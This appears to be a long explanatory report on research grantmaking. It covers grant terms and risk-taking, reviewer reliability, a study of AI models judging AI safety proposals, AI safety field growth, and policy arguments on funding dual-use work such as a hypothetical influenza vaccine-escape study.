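### Whether better terms make scientists bolder

Some funders give the scientists they already support more time and freedom, hoping they will attempt more long shots. The best-known evidence comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), in which Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared biomedical scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder, with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on the NIH. Howard Hughes supports people instead of set projects, renews them for long periods and tolerates early failure. NIH grants are shorter,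 pay for a stated plan, and are hard to renew without results.

The Howard Hughes scientists produced more highly influential papers and more papers with little impact, and they were more likely to change the direction of their research. A funder who believes in risky research would hope for this pattern, because taking more risks should lead to more failures as well as more successes.

However, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute chooses its investigators for their promise, so the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of selection. Comparing them with equally accomplished scientists helps, but a selection committee may notice qualities that don't appear in a publication record. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, also point out that the awards are larger, longer and less restrictive all at once. A funder therefore can't tell from the comparison which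 of these features to copy.

Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham ran a survey experiment with professors at about 150 of the largest US research universities. They asked the professors to imagine receiving an unexpected grant, of randomly varied amount and length, that they could spend on any project. They then asked how the grant would change the professors' work. The options included taking on riskier projects, working faster, moving into less familiar subjects, enlarging current projects and improving accuracy.

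Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. A professor without tenure may be looking for a job in three years and need publications by then, and a five-year grant doesn't remove that pressure. Larger grants made professors more likely to expand their existing work, while smaller ones made them more likely to explore. Neither length nor size affected how much attention they would give to accuracy. All the effects were small. Changing a grant's length or size by a realistic amount, about 15–30%, altered the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

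The survey also measured how professors value time against money. Myers and Tham assumed that the value of a grant of amount *A* and duration *D* is proportional to

*A*^γ × *D*^(1−γ)

where γ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher γ means that money matters more. They estimated γ at about 0.8, so professors value a 1% larger grant about four times as much as a 1% longer one. On average they would give up around $50,000 for an extra year. Under this formula, a team with $300,000 for two years would sacrifice only about $29,000 of it to have a third.

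Respondents were answering about an imaginary grant, and people may misjudge how they would behave. But they seem to have answered carefully, since the salaries they reported closely matched public records where those existed. Because the grant terms were random, differences in ability can't explain the results, as they might in the Howard Hughes comparison. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's terms affect who applies more than what recipients do afterwards. That makes it less likely that patient funding will turn cautious researchers into bold ones. Nobody on A's team has a secure job, so a longer grant would probably not lead to a more daring project.

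### Telling a long shot from a hopeless project

The case for long shots depends on funders being able to tell a 5% chance of success from a 0.1% chance. Nobody has tested directly whether they can, because a test would take hundreds of grants at each level and years of waiting. Several studies test the easier question of whether reviewers' opinions predict results, or at least agree with one another.

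NIH reviewers' scores give some indication of how productive a grant will be. *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), by Danielle Li and Leila Agha, examined more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even after accounting for applicants' track records. In 2016, Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the applications with the best scores and found that, within this group, scores predicted later productivity poorly. The two results are compatible because reviewers can separate strong applications from mediocre ones but struggle to rank the strong ones. When money is short, most funding decisions are between strong applications.

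Neither analysis covers applications that the NIH rejected. Citations are also a poor way to judge long shots. If one project in twenty transforms its field and the other nineteen produce nothing, the average citation count is little help in judging whether the reviewers picked the right twenty.

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, reviewed some of the rejected applications itself. The NIH's Transformative Research Award programme, which supports exceptionally innovative, high-risk research, then funded 8 to 12 of the 150–300 applications it received each year. In October 2016, the NIH told that year's unsuccessful applicants that they could send the same proposals to Open Philanthropy, and 120 did so within three weeks. According to Open Philanthropy's *Scientific Research Grants from the 2016 NIH Transformative Research Award RFP*, its reviewers read every abstract,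 kept 73 proposals, and spent three or four hours on each evaluation. They asked outside experts about some of the finalists. After about a year, Open Philanthropy funded four projects for a total of $10.8 million.

The largest grant, $6.4 million, went to a trial of a preventive cancer vaccine in 800 pet dogs. Vets would examine the dogs regularly for five years to see whether the vaccinated ones developed fewer tumours. Open Philanthropy thought even this trial was somewhat too small to detect the likely effects, and called it mainly exploratory. The other grants paid for an instrument to sequence single protein molecules ($2.1 million), research on how the yellow fever virus exploits the cells it infects ($1.5 million), and a stem cell treatment for damaged livers ($825,000). Open Philanthropy wrote both of its accounts around the time of the awards, so they cover its hopes for the projects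 and the reasons they might fail, but not the results. The accounts show that a funder can find proposals it likes among those another has rejected, but not whether it chose well.

The NIH's opinion of a proposal did almost nothing to predict Open Philanthropy's. Of the proposals that survived Open Philanthropy's first cut, 44% had reached the second phase of the NIH's review, and the proportion was similar among those it dropped. This is partly because Open Philanthropy wanted the greatest humanitarian benefit, while the NIH wanted research that would overturn scientific assumptions. The NIH had also turned down all 120 proposals, so the sample excluded the ones that both funders might have liked best.

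Open Philanthropy checked this by rating the abstracts of the 12 winning proposals without knowing the NIH's scores. The abstracts averaged 3.6 out of 5. All 12 would have passed the first cut, but so would 73 of the 120 rejected proposals, so this was not a demanding test. Its advisers were surprised that many proposals were fairly conventional, given the programme's purpose. They suspected that applicants make their ideas safer to get past a panel. If so, a funder that wants high-risk ideas may never see the best ones, however well it judges the applications it receives.

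### A test of judgement in AI safety

A recent experiment looks at the same problem in A's own field. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. To get human judgements for comparison, they had an AI model write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

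Before the discussions, another researcher agreed with a given preference between two proposals 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, agreement was 49% across all preferences and 68% among those the researcher felt strongly about, which were less than a fifth of the total. Baig and colleagues then kept only the strong preferences in which the two scores differed by at least two points. Estimated agreement among the remaining 92 pairs was 77%.

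So experienced people can agree about which proposal is better when the difference is large and they feel sure. But funders make most of their difficult decisions when the difference is small and they feel unsure. For instance, when the Long-Term Future Fund raised its threshold in 2023, it rejected some proposals it would previously have funded because they fell short by a few tenths of a point, and differences of that size may be mostly noise.

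Professional grantmakers might do better than these ten researchers, who spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, according to the schedule in *TASTE*. Open Philanthropy's reviewers spent hours. The proposals also came from a single AI model and may have resembled one another more than real applications do. Nobody carried out the projects, so we can't tell whether the researchers' judgments were accurate, even where they agreed.

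AI models don't yet solve this problem. The best of those tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. Almost all the others scored near chance, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. The difficulty therefore seems to lie in this kind of judgement, for which there are few clear answers to learn from.

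Low agreement among the advisers should make a funder doubt their figure of 5% for A and take more interest in cheap evidence. A few thousand dollars might be enough to run A's early lie detector on several more AI models and find out whether it fails everywhere or only under certain conditions. If it fails everywhere, A may be hopeless. If the failures follow a pattern, the team would have something to work on, and the funder would have better evidence than another adviser's opinion.

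### The growth of AI safety

AI safety has grown quickly while donors have funded its growth. The most detailed headcount, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalent workers in 2025, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy, advocacy and similar subjects. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 400.

The increase is probably smaller than it looks, because the 2025 list covers more organisations. The author estimates annual growth at 21% for technical staff and about 30% for the rest. At those rates, the field would have had roughly 570 people in 2022 and about doubled in three years, rather than nearly tripled. These figures are also uncertain, because the author estimated each organisation's staff from its website, LinkedIn and publications, and assumed that it had been the same size since its founding,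 which means Google DeepMind is counted as having had 30 safety researchers in 2010.

Readers found both overcounts and undercounts. One organisation appeared twice in the technical list, and a researcher at another said that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the relevant risks. But another reader noticed that each revision had also raised the figures for earlier years, as the author found people whom previous counts had missed. That reader suggested that the current total might be too low by 50–100%.

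Funding for AI safety has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders, and its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Some grants are counted twice because one funder gave money to another, and several of the 2026 figures are guesses. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for $250 million of the total, but by November it had not published a list of its grants in this area.

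These figures don't show that the money brought people into the field, since most of it arrived after the latest headcount. AI systems also improved greatly over these years, which would have drawn both researchers and donors to the subject even if neither had influenced the other. AI companies employ many of the people in the count and pay them from their own revenue. Donors may also respond to growth, because a field with more organisations has more places to send money.

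Growth that follows grants can be misleading evidence that the grants caused it, as American environmentalism shows. Between 1965 and 1970, the share of Americans who told Gallup that pollution was among the problems needing more government attention rose from 17% to 53%. Foundations helped to start many environmental organisations then, but Muehlhauser thinks that the movement grew mainly from the grassroots. A foundation that had launched a large programme in 1965 could have cited the 1970 poll as proof of its success.

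A better comparison would be with a similar field that received less philanthropic money, and the closest available is the rest of AI research. A reader of the headcount estimated that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30–40% a year, against 21% for technical safety. If that is right, safety has been shrinking as a share of AI research despite the grants. The grants may still have helped, because the share might have fallen further without them, and companies building AI can offer salaries that no charity can match. But the growth of safety research is weak evidence that they did, since the rest of AI research appears to have grown faster.

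Evidence about individuals could be more conclusive. Asya Bergal's survey of career influences had no comparison group of similar people who had missed out on the programmes. Funders create such a group whenever they run out of money before funding every applicant they think deserves it. For example, a round that Manifund hosted in 2026 received 581 applications, of which reviewers endorsed 91. The $1 million available paid for only 33 projects, so at least 58 endorsed applicants went unfunded in that round. Someone could ask the funded applicants and the endorsed but unfunded ones in 2031 where they are working. If the funder had chosen by lottery among applicants whom reviewers rated about equally, the grants would be the most likely explanation for any large difference between the groups.

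## Should a funder back useful work that lies close to harmful work? Two views

Application B would probably produce its list of the mutations that let influenza escape current vaccines, and both vaccine manufacturers and attackers could use that list. Some grantmakers would fund B and manage the danger. Others would turn it down even if its benefits appeared to outweigh its harms, because they don't trust anyone to make that comparison. Hardly anyone would fund every project of this kind or refuse them all. The two sides disagree about what a funder should do when it can't tell whether a project's benefits outweigh its harms.

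### Defence needs knowledge of attack

People who build defences have to know what they are defending against. Vaccine developers study how viruses escape immunity. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can't screen out dangerous orders unless someone tells them which sequences are dangerous. BlueDot lists two more examples from biosecurity. In red-teaming, a friendly team attacks a defensive system to find its weaknesses. In threat modelling, researchers work out how an attack might unfold so that defenders can decide what to prepare for. Both produce documents that could help an attacker, so a funder who refused all work with that risk would refuse much of biosecurity.

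This argument shows only that some people must have the knowledge. BlueDot treats dual use as a spectrum, from work that researchers should do openly, to work for controlled settings with experienced colleagues, to work that needs serious information security or even classification. Few organisations make influenza vaccines, so B's team could give them the list without publishing it.

BlueDot also warns that a dual-use tool does more harm than good if only attackers end up using it. Before paying for B, a funder could therefore ask the manufacturers whether they would change a vaccine based on such a list. If they wouldn't, most of the case for B disappears.

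### How much one grant adds

A $300,000 grant is tiny compared with what the world spends on virology, and even smaller compared with what companies spend on making AI more powerful, so refusing one may prevent little harm.

The history of US embryo research gives this argument some support, because the field survived the withdrawal of the country's largest funder. In 1996, Congress banned federal funding for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. Sandberg recounts in *Differential Technology Development* that private funders carried on, and that some states put up their own money to keep the research from moving abroad.

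Anders Sandberg, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also discusses Bostrom's much broader technology completion conjecture. It holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could provide. If that is true, refusing B can only change when someone finds the mutations.

But a delay could still reduce the harm, because vaccines may be better if the list appears ten years later. The argument also applies to the project's benefits, because if rival laboratories are about to find the same mutations, B won't do much for manufacturers either. B's supporters need to show that rivals are less likely to provide the project's benefits than its harms, perhaps because this team already works with manufacturers and its rivals don't.

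Which field a funder has in mind also matters, because B is a negligible part of virology but might be one of only four groups in the world able to do this particular work. Funders have more power over research than over most activities. Sandberg finds that bans affect research more than they affect the use of a technology, because researchers mostly work in the open, obey the law and depend on funding and prestige.

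### Speeding up protection

Bostrom proposed in 2002 that people should try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. He returned to this idea, now usually called differential technology development, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The idea is based on the observation that the order in which technologies arrive can matter even if they all arrive eventually. Sandberg's example is that the Americas would have avoided their great epidemics if vaccines had come before long sea voyages.

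Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for governments, companies and philanthropic funders of research. Their model was climate policy, which has promoted low-emission technologies as well as restricting emissions. The journal version, Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, changed the name but kept the argument. It recommends delaying technologies that increase a risk and advancing three kinds that reduce it:

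- **Safety technologies** change the dangerous technology itself. Sandberg's example is the locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s to prevent unauthorised use. (The armed forces resented them and may have set the codes to a row of zeros.)
- **Defensive technologies** leave the dangerous thing as it is but reduce the damage it does, as a vaccine does with a virus.
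- **Substitute technologies** provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

Solar power also shows that money can change the timing. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total number shipped, and early support paid for the first doublings, when solar electricity was still uncompetitive. Encryption that can withstand quantum computers is another example. The US government published its first standards for it in 2024, when nobody had built a quantum computer that could break the older kind.

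Small funders can't copy programmes on this scale. Sandberg thinks they have the best chance in understudied areas, where researchers learn a great deal from the first investigations, and with technologies that act directly on the danger and improve on something that already works.

The approach requires funders to know which technologies are protective, and inventors are poor judges of this. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he answered that it would "make war impossible". Sandberg accepts that such predictions are often unreliable but thinks some cases are clear, particularly when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology. Sandbrink and colleagues claim only that predicting a technology's effects and changing its timing are "sometimes viable".

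Differential technology development supports B less than it first appears to. An updated vaccine would be defensive, but B produces a list of escape mutations, which would become public when the paper came out. Manufacturers would then need months to make and distribute a new vaccine, so the danger would come before the protection. The team could avoid this by keeping the list private until the vaccine was ready. A funder could also look for a substitute. For disputed research on dangerous pathogens, Sandberg suggests supporting universal vaccines that would work against a whole class of them. If such a project needs no list of escape mutations, differential technology development favours it over B.

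### Staying involved: the grant to OpenAI

A funder who avoids a risky area leaves it to people who may care less about the risks, and has no say in what they do. Western governments used similar reasoning when they paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. In AI, the best-known case is Open Philanthropy's March 2017 grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years.

In 2017, OpenAI was a young non-profit that spent most of its effort on advancing AI. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general funding instead. Under the proposal, Holden Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and said the case for the grant depended on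 it.

Open Philanthropy's staff believed that leading AI research organisations would be essential to making AI safe, because they employed the best researchers, could make safety a respectable subject, and would help to shape policy if very powerful AI seemed near. Only OpenAI and DeepMind appeared to be leaders in this sense. If AI capable of transforming society arrived within 20 years, Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for more work on safety and on future policy problems.

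Critics objected to the price straight away. In a discussion under the 2017 blog post *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, one participant considered the more charitable explanation that the money would pay for a good safety programme that OpenAI's internal politics had made hard to fund, but noted that this would contradict Open Philanthropy's account.

Open Philanthropy also had a conflict of interest. Two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, which let readers discount its judgement but did not give them an independent one.

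Some people later made a more serious criticism, that OpenAI has done more harm than good by speeding up AI development and increasing excitement about it, leaving less time to prepare. Karnofsky has agreed that faster progress is bad, all else being equal.

Open Philanthropy had planned to ask afterwards whether OpenAI was still a leading AI organisation and whether the partnership had changed what it did. OpenAI has certainly remained a leader, so that part of the reasoning was correct and looks more impressive now than it did in 2017. The partnership's effect is much harder to judge. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, an EA Forum discussion, a commenter who seems to have known about the negotiations says that Karnofsky pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to prove what difference any one director makes. The commenter also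 says that OpenAI didn't depend on the grant and that its co-founder Sam Altman would have been perfectly happy without it.

If that is right, the grant did little to speed up AI, but the $30 million also bought little leverage, and Karnofsky might have gotten the seat for less. Later events suggest that even a majority of the board had limited power. In November 2023, two years after Karnofsky had left, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within a week he was back and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

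The case supports a modest version of the argument for involvement. A funder can get information and a hearing, but it can't expect control over an organisation that has plenty of other money. B's funder would be in a stronger position because it would be paying for the whole project and could refuse to pay until the team agreed on who would see the list.

### What a funder can't take back

Those who oppose funding useful work that lies close to harmful work point out that a funder can stop paying for a project but can't withdraw a published result. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, in an essay on information hazards in biology, give the example of the smallpox genome. Putting it online wasn't particularly dangerous at the time, because nobody could build a virus from its sequence. DNA synthesis then became cheap, which made the same information hazardous.

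People whose job is to judge danger also make this kind of mistake. In the Soviet Union in the 1960s, Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to design surfaces that don't reflect radar. According to Sandberg, military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret. American engineers translated his book and used it in developing a stealth bomber.

These examples favour waiting. A funder who turns B down this year can usually fund it next year with more knowledge, but one who pays for B and regrets it can't make people forget the list. But if an influenza strain that escapes the vaccine appears in the meantime, people whom B might have saved will die.

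Secrecy can also be dangerous. Researchers who don't hear about a hazard won't change their safety procedures, and outsiders can't object to a risky experiment they don't know about. Crawford and colleagues describe how, in the early 1970s, a graduate student told people outside her laboratory about a plan to use a virus to transfer genes. One of them raised a danger that her laboratory hadn't fully considered. A few years later, biologists agreed to suspend such experiments until they had discussed the risks at the Asilomar conference.

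More recently, junior biosecurity researchers have complained that senior colleagues won't say which threats worry them, so newcomers keep returning to a few approved ideas, such as protective equipment. A funder that refuses projects because of information hazards may therefore weaken the field meant to deal with them. The danger of publication is a good reason to settle who will see B's list before paying for it, but a weaker reason to refuse B altogether. Even so, some of the knowledge will leave with the laboratory's students and staff, whatever the team agrees to.

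### Limited benefits and very large harms

The usual way to weigh dual-use research is to multiply the size of each possible benefit or harm by its probability. Evans (2015), in *Dual-use decision making*, argues that this leaves out the people and institutions needed to put a result to use. Research prevents disease only if companies develop a vaccine, regulators approve it, factories make enough of it and health workers deliver it, while someone who wants to cause an epidemic may not need anyone's cooperation.

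B's 80% chance of success is therefore only the first step. Suppose there is a 70% chance that manufacturers act on the list, a 70% chance that regulators approve the new vaccine in time, and a 70% chance that it reaches the people who need it. The chance that B saves any lives falls to about 27%. (An attacker also needs materials and skill and may fail at several points, so a fair estimate has to reduce both sides.)

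Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, estimate that if H5N1 bird flu spread between people and remained about as deadly as in known cases, it could kill 20 million to 1.6 billion people. B wouldn't create such a virus, but if it added a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster on that scale, the expected toll would be 20 to 1,600 deaths. The same $300,000 spent on malaria prevention would save about sixty lives. Nobody could defend the one-in-a-million figure with much confidence, but even if everyone accepted it, B could look acceptable at the low end of the range and terrible at the high end.

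Opponents of such research often say that its benefits are limited while its harms are not. This is true of a project with an ordinary aim, such as a cheaper drug, that also creates a small risk of catastrophe. It is less true of defences against catastrophe, because preventing a pandemic does as much good as causing one does harm. For B, the balance of benefit and harm depends on whether a vaccine-escaping strain is more likely to come from nature or from an attacker, and on whether manufacturers would use the list before an attacker could.

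Anyone who multiplies tiny chances by huge numbers can also find a reason to stop almost anything. Evans and colleagues note that repressive governments routinely defend censorship by citing the dangers of what they suppress, and warn that crude cost-benefit reasoning can become "an alibi for authoritarianism". They don't conclude that scientists should decide for themselves, because scientists often lack the security information needed to judge the risk and need publications to advance their careers.

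In 2005, a US advisory board voted unanimously to let the journal *Science* publish a paper on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. The journal's editor said he would have published it even if the board had voted against publication. Evans and colleagues think that some restriction of such research is justified, but that officials shouldn't impose it based on their own estimates without outside oversight.

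These arguments are about government censorship, and a foundation that declines to fund B isn't censoring anyone, since the team can apply elsewhere. But where one or two funders dominate a field, a refusal can come close to a ban, and a foundation doesn't have to explain its decisions as a public authority would. A dominant funder that refuses a project should be able to explain how it could plausibly lead to harm, and should let the applicants respond.

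### The most optimistic funder decides

Suppose several funders consider B separately, and all of them want only to do good. Unknown to them, B would do $1 million more harm than good. Each funder estimates its value with a random error that follows a normal distribution, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $1 million. A funder will approve B by mistake if its error is more than $1 million on the optimistic side, which happens about 16% of the time. If *p* is the chance that one funder makes this mistake and *N* is the number of funders, the chance that at least one of them pays for B is

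1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If four funders decide independently and each has an 84% chance of correctly rejecting B, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 50%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this effect and worked out its consequences in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since everyone else valued the item at less. The problem arises because the highest estimate decides the outcome, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased.

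Having more funders raises the chance that someone will pay for a harmful project, but also the chance that someone will pay for a good one. Sandberg regards the second effect as a blessing for protective technology, because one supporter is enough. The table applies the same assumptions to a project with a net harm of $1 million and one with a net benefit of $1 million.

| Number of funders | Chance that someone funds the harmful project | Chance that everyone rejects the good project |
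|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.06% |
| 10 | 82% | almost zero |

Having many independent funders is therefore good for long shots such as A, where a mistake usually just wastes money, but much riskier for projects like B.

A funder can protect against the effect by raising its own standard. If projects are worth nothing on average, and their true values vary as much as the funders' errors do, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two funders should approve a project only if it appears to be worth at least 0.54 standard deviations. With four funders, the threshold is a full standard deviation, or $1 million in the example. Funders could also pool their information or vote. Letting one person decide would remove the bias too, if that person were chosen by a trait unrelated to optimism, such as height. But the funders would first have to tell one another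 about the project, and if it involves an information hazard, sharing those details may be part of the danger.

The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that a general rule of deferring to others would slow progress everywhere. It cites people who did much good by acting alone, such as Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle does badly when tested against history, because mavericks often brought about what people now see as progress. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that deference to authority used to be so strong that extra boldness was useful. Science now rewards originality, so they suspect that the curse is more dangerous than it was.

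The objection is persuasive for most research, but less so for work where one mistake could kill many people. Crawford and colleagues give an example of someone ignoring a refusal. In 1997, New Zealand's authorities turned down a request to release a virus that kills rabbits. The virus soon began to spread anyway, and officials believe farmers smuggled it in.

### Applicants whom others have turned down

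Linch Zhang of the Long-Term Future Fund has described how adverse selection causes a similar problem in practice. New donors find an impressive project that nobody has funded, without knowing that other funders have rejected it for confidential reasons. In one of Zhang's anonymised cases, a previous funder had serious doubts about the applicant's competence to work in a sensitive field. In another, the fund managers couldn't tell a supposed safety project from ordinary research on making AI more capable. Some donors said they had funded projects because they were sure the fund would have, but it had already rejected several of those projects.

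Suppose half of the projects near harmful work are good and half are harmful, and each funder judges 84% of them correctly. If a funder likes a project but learns that one other funder has rejected it, the two opinions cancel out, and the funder should put the chance that it is harmful at 50%. If two others have rejected it, that chance rises to 84%.

Real rejections are weaker evidence than this. Zhang says most projects were rejected because their benefits didn't justify their cost, not because they were dangerous. Funders who share advisers can also share mistakes, so two rejections may reflect only one opinion. The TASTE experiment suggested that judgements of research proposals can also be poor. Zhang describes one case where his own worries about an applicant did not come true after another funder provided the money.

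A grantmaker at Manifund replied to Zhang that trying to avoid every bad grant might forgo more good than the harm it prevented. Suppose a hundred projects include one that does 1,000 units of good, four that each do 100 units of harm, and 95 that do nothing. Funding them all does 600 units of net good. If instead two projects each do 1,000 units of good and three each do 1,000 units of harm, funding them all does 1,000 units of net harm. The grantmaker thought the first pattern was more typical. He may well be right about AI safety projects in general, but a portfolio of projects like B could easily follow the second.

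B's funder should therefore ask the team where else it has applied, then ask those funders whether safety was a reason for their decision. When Zhang wrote, the Long-Term Future Fund and one team at Open Philanthropy had been sharing information for about a year, although privacy rules prevented this for most applications.

### When useful research reaches something dangerous first

A project can also be dangerous because of what researchers discover along the way. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls it technology coupling when developing one technology tends to bring about another, because the second is either a necessary step toward the first or an obvious next step after it. His main example is whole brain emulation, which would scan a human brain in great detail and run a working model of it on a computer. Some people hoped this would be a safer route to powerful AI, since an emulated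 person might keep human values.

Researchers trying to emulate a brain would learn a great deal about how brains work before they succeeded. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom predicted that their efforts "would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI", meaning AI that borrows some of the brain's methods without reproducing a particular mind. Such a system might have human-like abilities without human values, and its designers might not understand it well. A funder that backed emulation because it seemed safe could therefore help create the kind of AI it most wanted to avoid.

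Even successful emulation might only postpone the problem. In *Superintelligence 27*, her reading guide to the book, Katja Grace writes that emulations would probably make the first transition to machine intelligence less risky, but a second transition, to AI designed from scratch, could follow. She considers the case for emulation stronger for someone who doubts that humans can learn to control AI by themselves, and weaker for someone who worries about brain-inspired AI.

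Others thought funders could influence which technology came first. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compared the safety of the three routes and argued that tiny probes for recording brain activity could make emulation more likely to arrive before brain-inspired AI. Foresight Institute's *Advancing safe AI neurotech BCI and WBE for AI alignment* is more hopeful, suggesting that emulation research could improve our understanding of human nature and so help give AI the right aims.

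Today's most powerful AI systems are language models, and emulation research contributed little to them. Artificial neural networks take a basic idea from the brain, but their developers didn't need a detailed scan of one. Bostrom's warning about this particular sequence is therefore somewhat weaker now. To use his argument, funders must also predict two technologies, and the order in which they will arrive, far in advance.

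The general question is still useful when a project will reach its intermediate steps soon. To build a lie detector, A's team must get better at reading the internal activity of AI models. If that skill helps companies make models more powerful before the detector works, the project could do harm even though nobody would misuse a lie detector. A funder can ask the applicants what they expect to have after six months and who else would want it.

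### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about the size of the spillovers. Supporters of B assume the list would give attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, while opponents assume it would save attackers years of work. Similarly, A's supporters expect its methods to contribute little to more powerful AI. Someone who revised these estimates could switch sides without changing their values.

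The two sides also disagree about whether lure effects make a research area safer or more dangerous. If funding B drew in careful virologists who set the area's standards, the grant could make the area safer even if some knowledge leaked out. But funding B could be a mistake if it mainly attracted careless imitators, even if B's own team made no errors. The OpenAI grant raises the same question, because it could have drawn safety-minded researchers into the company or helped it recruit people who then made AI more powerful.

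Finally, they disagree about whether reviewers catch dangerous work. Funding B and managing the risk makes sense only if reviewers can recognise a dangerous result before it spreads, which the Soviet censors failed to do with Ufimtsev's work. But a funder who prefers to avoid risky work also relies on reviewers to identify it. If reviewers miss most dangers, that funder will reject some conspicuous projects like B and keep funding dangerous ones that look harmless.

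## How much funded research spills over into harmful uses

Nobody has measured how much the results of a project like Application B, the list of mutations that let influenza escape vaccines, would help an attacker. But economists have measured how far useful knowledge spreads beyond the grants that paid for it, and epidemiologists have estimated how often an altered virus might escape from a laboratory. Some researchers have also started trying to measure how much AI safety research makes AI more powerful.

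### Patents that build on public grants

Economists often trace spillovers through patents, because every patent has a date and an owner, and patent offices sort them into thousands of narrow classes of technology. Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, used patents to study grants that the US Department of Energy makes to small firms. Officials may pick technologies that are about to advance anyway, so simply comparing technologies that received more money with those that received less could be misleading. Myers and Lanahan instead used a natural experiment. Some states automatically top up the federal grants of local firms, so two technologies with the same federal funding can differ in total funding only because of where their winning firms are located.

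They also wanted to include inventors who learn from a grantee without citing it. They compared the wording of the Department's funding topics with that of existing patents to identify the patent classes each topic was meant to advance. They then counted new patents in those classes, whoever owned them. For every patent the grantees produced, other inventors produced three more. About 60% of these spillovers were in the United States, and many were in technologies substantially different from the ones the grants targeted.

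According to the National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5*, an earlier version of the research found that it took about $2.3 million to produce one extra US patent closely matching a grant's purpose, but only $0.3 million if loosely related patents counted too. So for each closely matched patent, the money led to about seven that were less closely related. These figures are rough. The statistical margin on the $2.3 million estimate runs from $1.4 million to $6.3 million, and the same version found between 0.5 and 2.5 spillover patents for each grantee patent, depending on how strictly the patents had to match.

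It also found that spillovers can be negative. Inventors in the grantees' own states patented more, but those in other states patented less in the same technologies, perhaps because they didn't want to compete with subsidised firms. If something similar happens with dangerous research, a grant to one laboratory might discourage a few of its rivals.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, found a similar spread in medicine. Each of the NIH's institutes, most of which cover one disease or part of the body, funds applications in rank order until its money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are about equally good, so which side they fall on is largely luck. Some research areas have more than their share just above the cutoff and receive a windfall. Azoulay and his co-authors checked that these windfalls looked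 random, then compared how many patents companies later took out in lucky and unlucky areas. They counted patents that cited an NIH-funded paper or a paper on a closely related subject.

An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to about 2.7 more company patents. When Azoulay and colleagues divided the patents by disease, they estimated 1.4 more in the disease area that had received the money and 2.2 more in others. These estimates come from separate calculations, so they don't add up to 2.7. They suggest that the funding benefits other disease areas partly because much of what the NIH funds is basic biology. For example, the National Cancer Institute might pay for a study of cell division in frog embryos that later helps research on ageing.

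The windfall estimate has a wide margin of error, from roughly zero to 5.3 patents per $10 million. Another method used all changes in an area's funding, not only the windfalls, and gave 3.6, with a margin of about 2 to 5. At 2.7 patents per $10 million, twelve grants of B's size would together lead to one patent. The average is useful for planning a large programme, but almost useless for predicting what one $300,000 project will lead to.

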